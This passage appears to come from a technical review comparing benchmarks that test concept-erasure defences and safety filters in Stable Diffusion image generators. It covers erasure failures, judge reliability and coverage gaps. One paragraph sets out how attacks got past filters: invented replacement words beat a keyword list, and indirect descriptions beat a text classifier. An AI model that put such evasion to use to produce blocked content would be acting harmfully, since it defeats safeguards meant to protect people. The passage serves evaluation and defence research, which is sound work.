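The copyright results are much worse than HUB's. UCE left the target character in 3.4% of pictures in HUB, but here it failed on 54.5% of copyright prompts and severely damaged other pictures. HUB erased one character at a time, whereas here one model had to suppress many. UCE had already shown the same weakness with long lists of artists. Results from single erasures are therefore not a reliable guide for a developer who needs to block a long list of characters.

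The nine methods do not include AdvUnlearn or Receler. RECE is the closest to adversarial training because it searches repeatedly. On prompts that nobody had optimised to defeat the defence, its sexual risk ratio was 39.9%, compared with 61.8% for UCE, which makes a single edit. However, its FID was worse, at 23.05 compared with 16.60. The damage grew with the range of content, and for copyright and political content the repeated edits left no working model.

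The study also included five attacks, but its main comparison tested them against filters rather than these nine defences. On unattacked prompts, a combination of four filters lowered the average risk ratio from 79% to 9%. This probably overstates how well the filters work, because the researchers wrote a keyword list to suit the benchmark's categories. The attacks got past that list by replacing risky words with invented ones, and got past a text classifier by using indirect descriptions.

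HUB's nudity rates may be well below the true ones because it relied on Q16 to judge nudity. In the filter test, explicit pornography still got past Q16 on 83% of prompts, compared with 98% without a filter, although Q16 was much better at catching violence and disturbing content. JailbreakDiffBench had also found that Q16 missed most harmful pictures. HUB's ranking for nudity may therefore partly reflect which pictures Q16 recognises.

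### What the benchmarks cover

The three benchmarks overlap less than their aims suggest. Only SLD, UCE and MACE appear in all of them.

| | HUB | eval-unlearn leaderboard | T2I-RiskyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model for the defences | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
| Concepts | 10 celebrities, 10 styles, 10 characters, 3 kinds of unsafe content | Nudity | 6 categories with 14 subcategories |
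| Defences inside the generator | 7 | 12 | 9 |
| Use of adversarial training | Receler | AdvUnlearn | None, though RECE is similar |
| Attacks on these defences | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion | None in the main comparison |
| Judges | Q16, a celebrity detector, a vision-language model | NudeNet | A vision-language model told what to look for |
| Test of closely related subjects | Yes | No | No |

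Both of the larger benchmarks found that UCE protects only weakly against sexual content, which supports the later tests of UCE over its developers' more favourable ones. Both also found that named people are easier to suppress than broad kinds of content. HUB's results for related words confirm that a model can score well on FID despite serious damage, as smaller studies had suggested.

The three benchmarks do not resolve the main disagreements about adversarial training, such as the widely different failure rates published for AdvUnlearn and STEREO under UnlearnDiffAtk. None of them uses UnlearnDiffAtk or the learned-embedding attack CCE, and none includes STEREO, RACE, S-GRACE or AEGIS. M-ErasureBench tests learned embeddings, but it includes only one of the adversarially trained methods discussed here, Receler.

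The attacks are also limited. HUB uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The eval-unlearn library can search for new ones, but its Ring-A-Bell test also lets users skip the search and supply their own. Eval-Learn's documentation warns that hand-written prompts will probably give lower attack success rates, and that these lower rates are not evidence of better erasure. None of the three benchmarks tests whether fine-tuning brings back an erased concept.

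All the defence results come from Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, both released in 2022. Zhang and colleagues also ran their prompts on seven newer or larger models without added defences, and six had a higher average risk ratio than v1.4. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that worked on those two models. But HiDream and Janus Pro, which were not used to select prompts, also reached about 90%, compared with 79% for v1.4.

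Mansi and colleagues plan to add Stable Diffusion v2 and SDXL to their library. Both are older U-Net models, so adding them would not show whether these defences work on transformer-based models such as FLUX.
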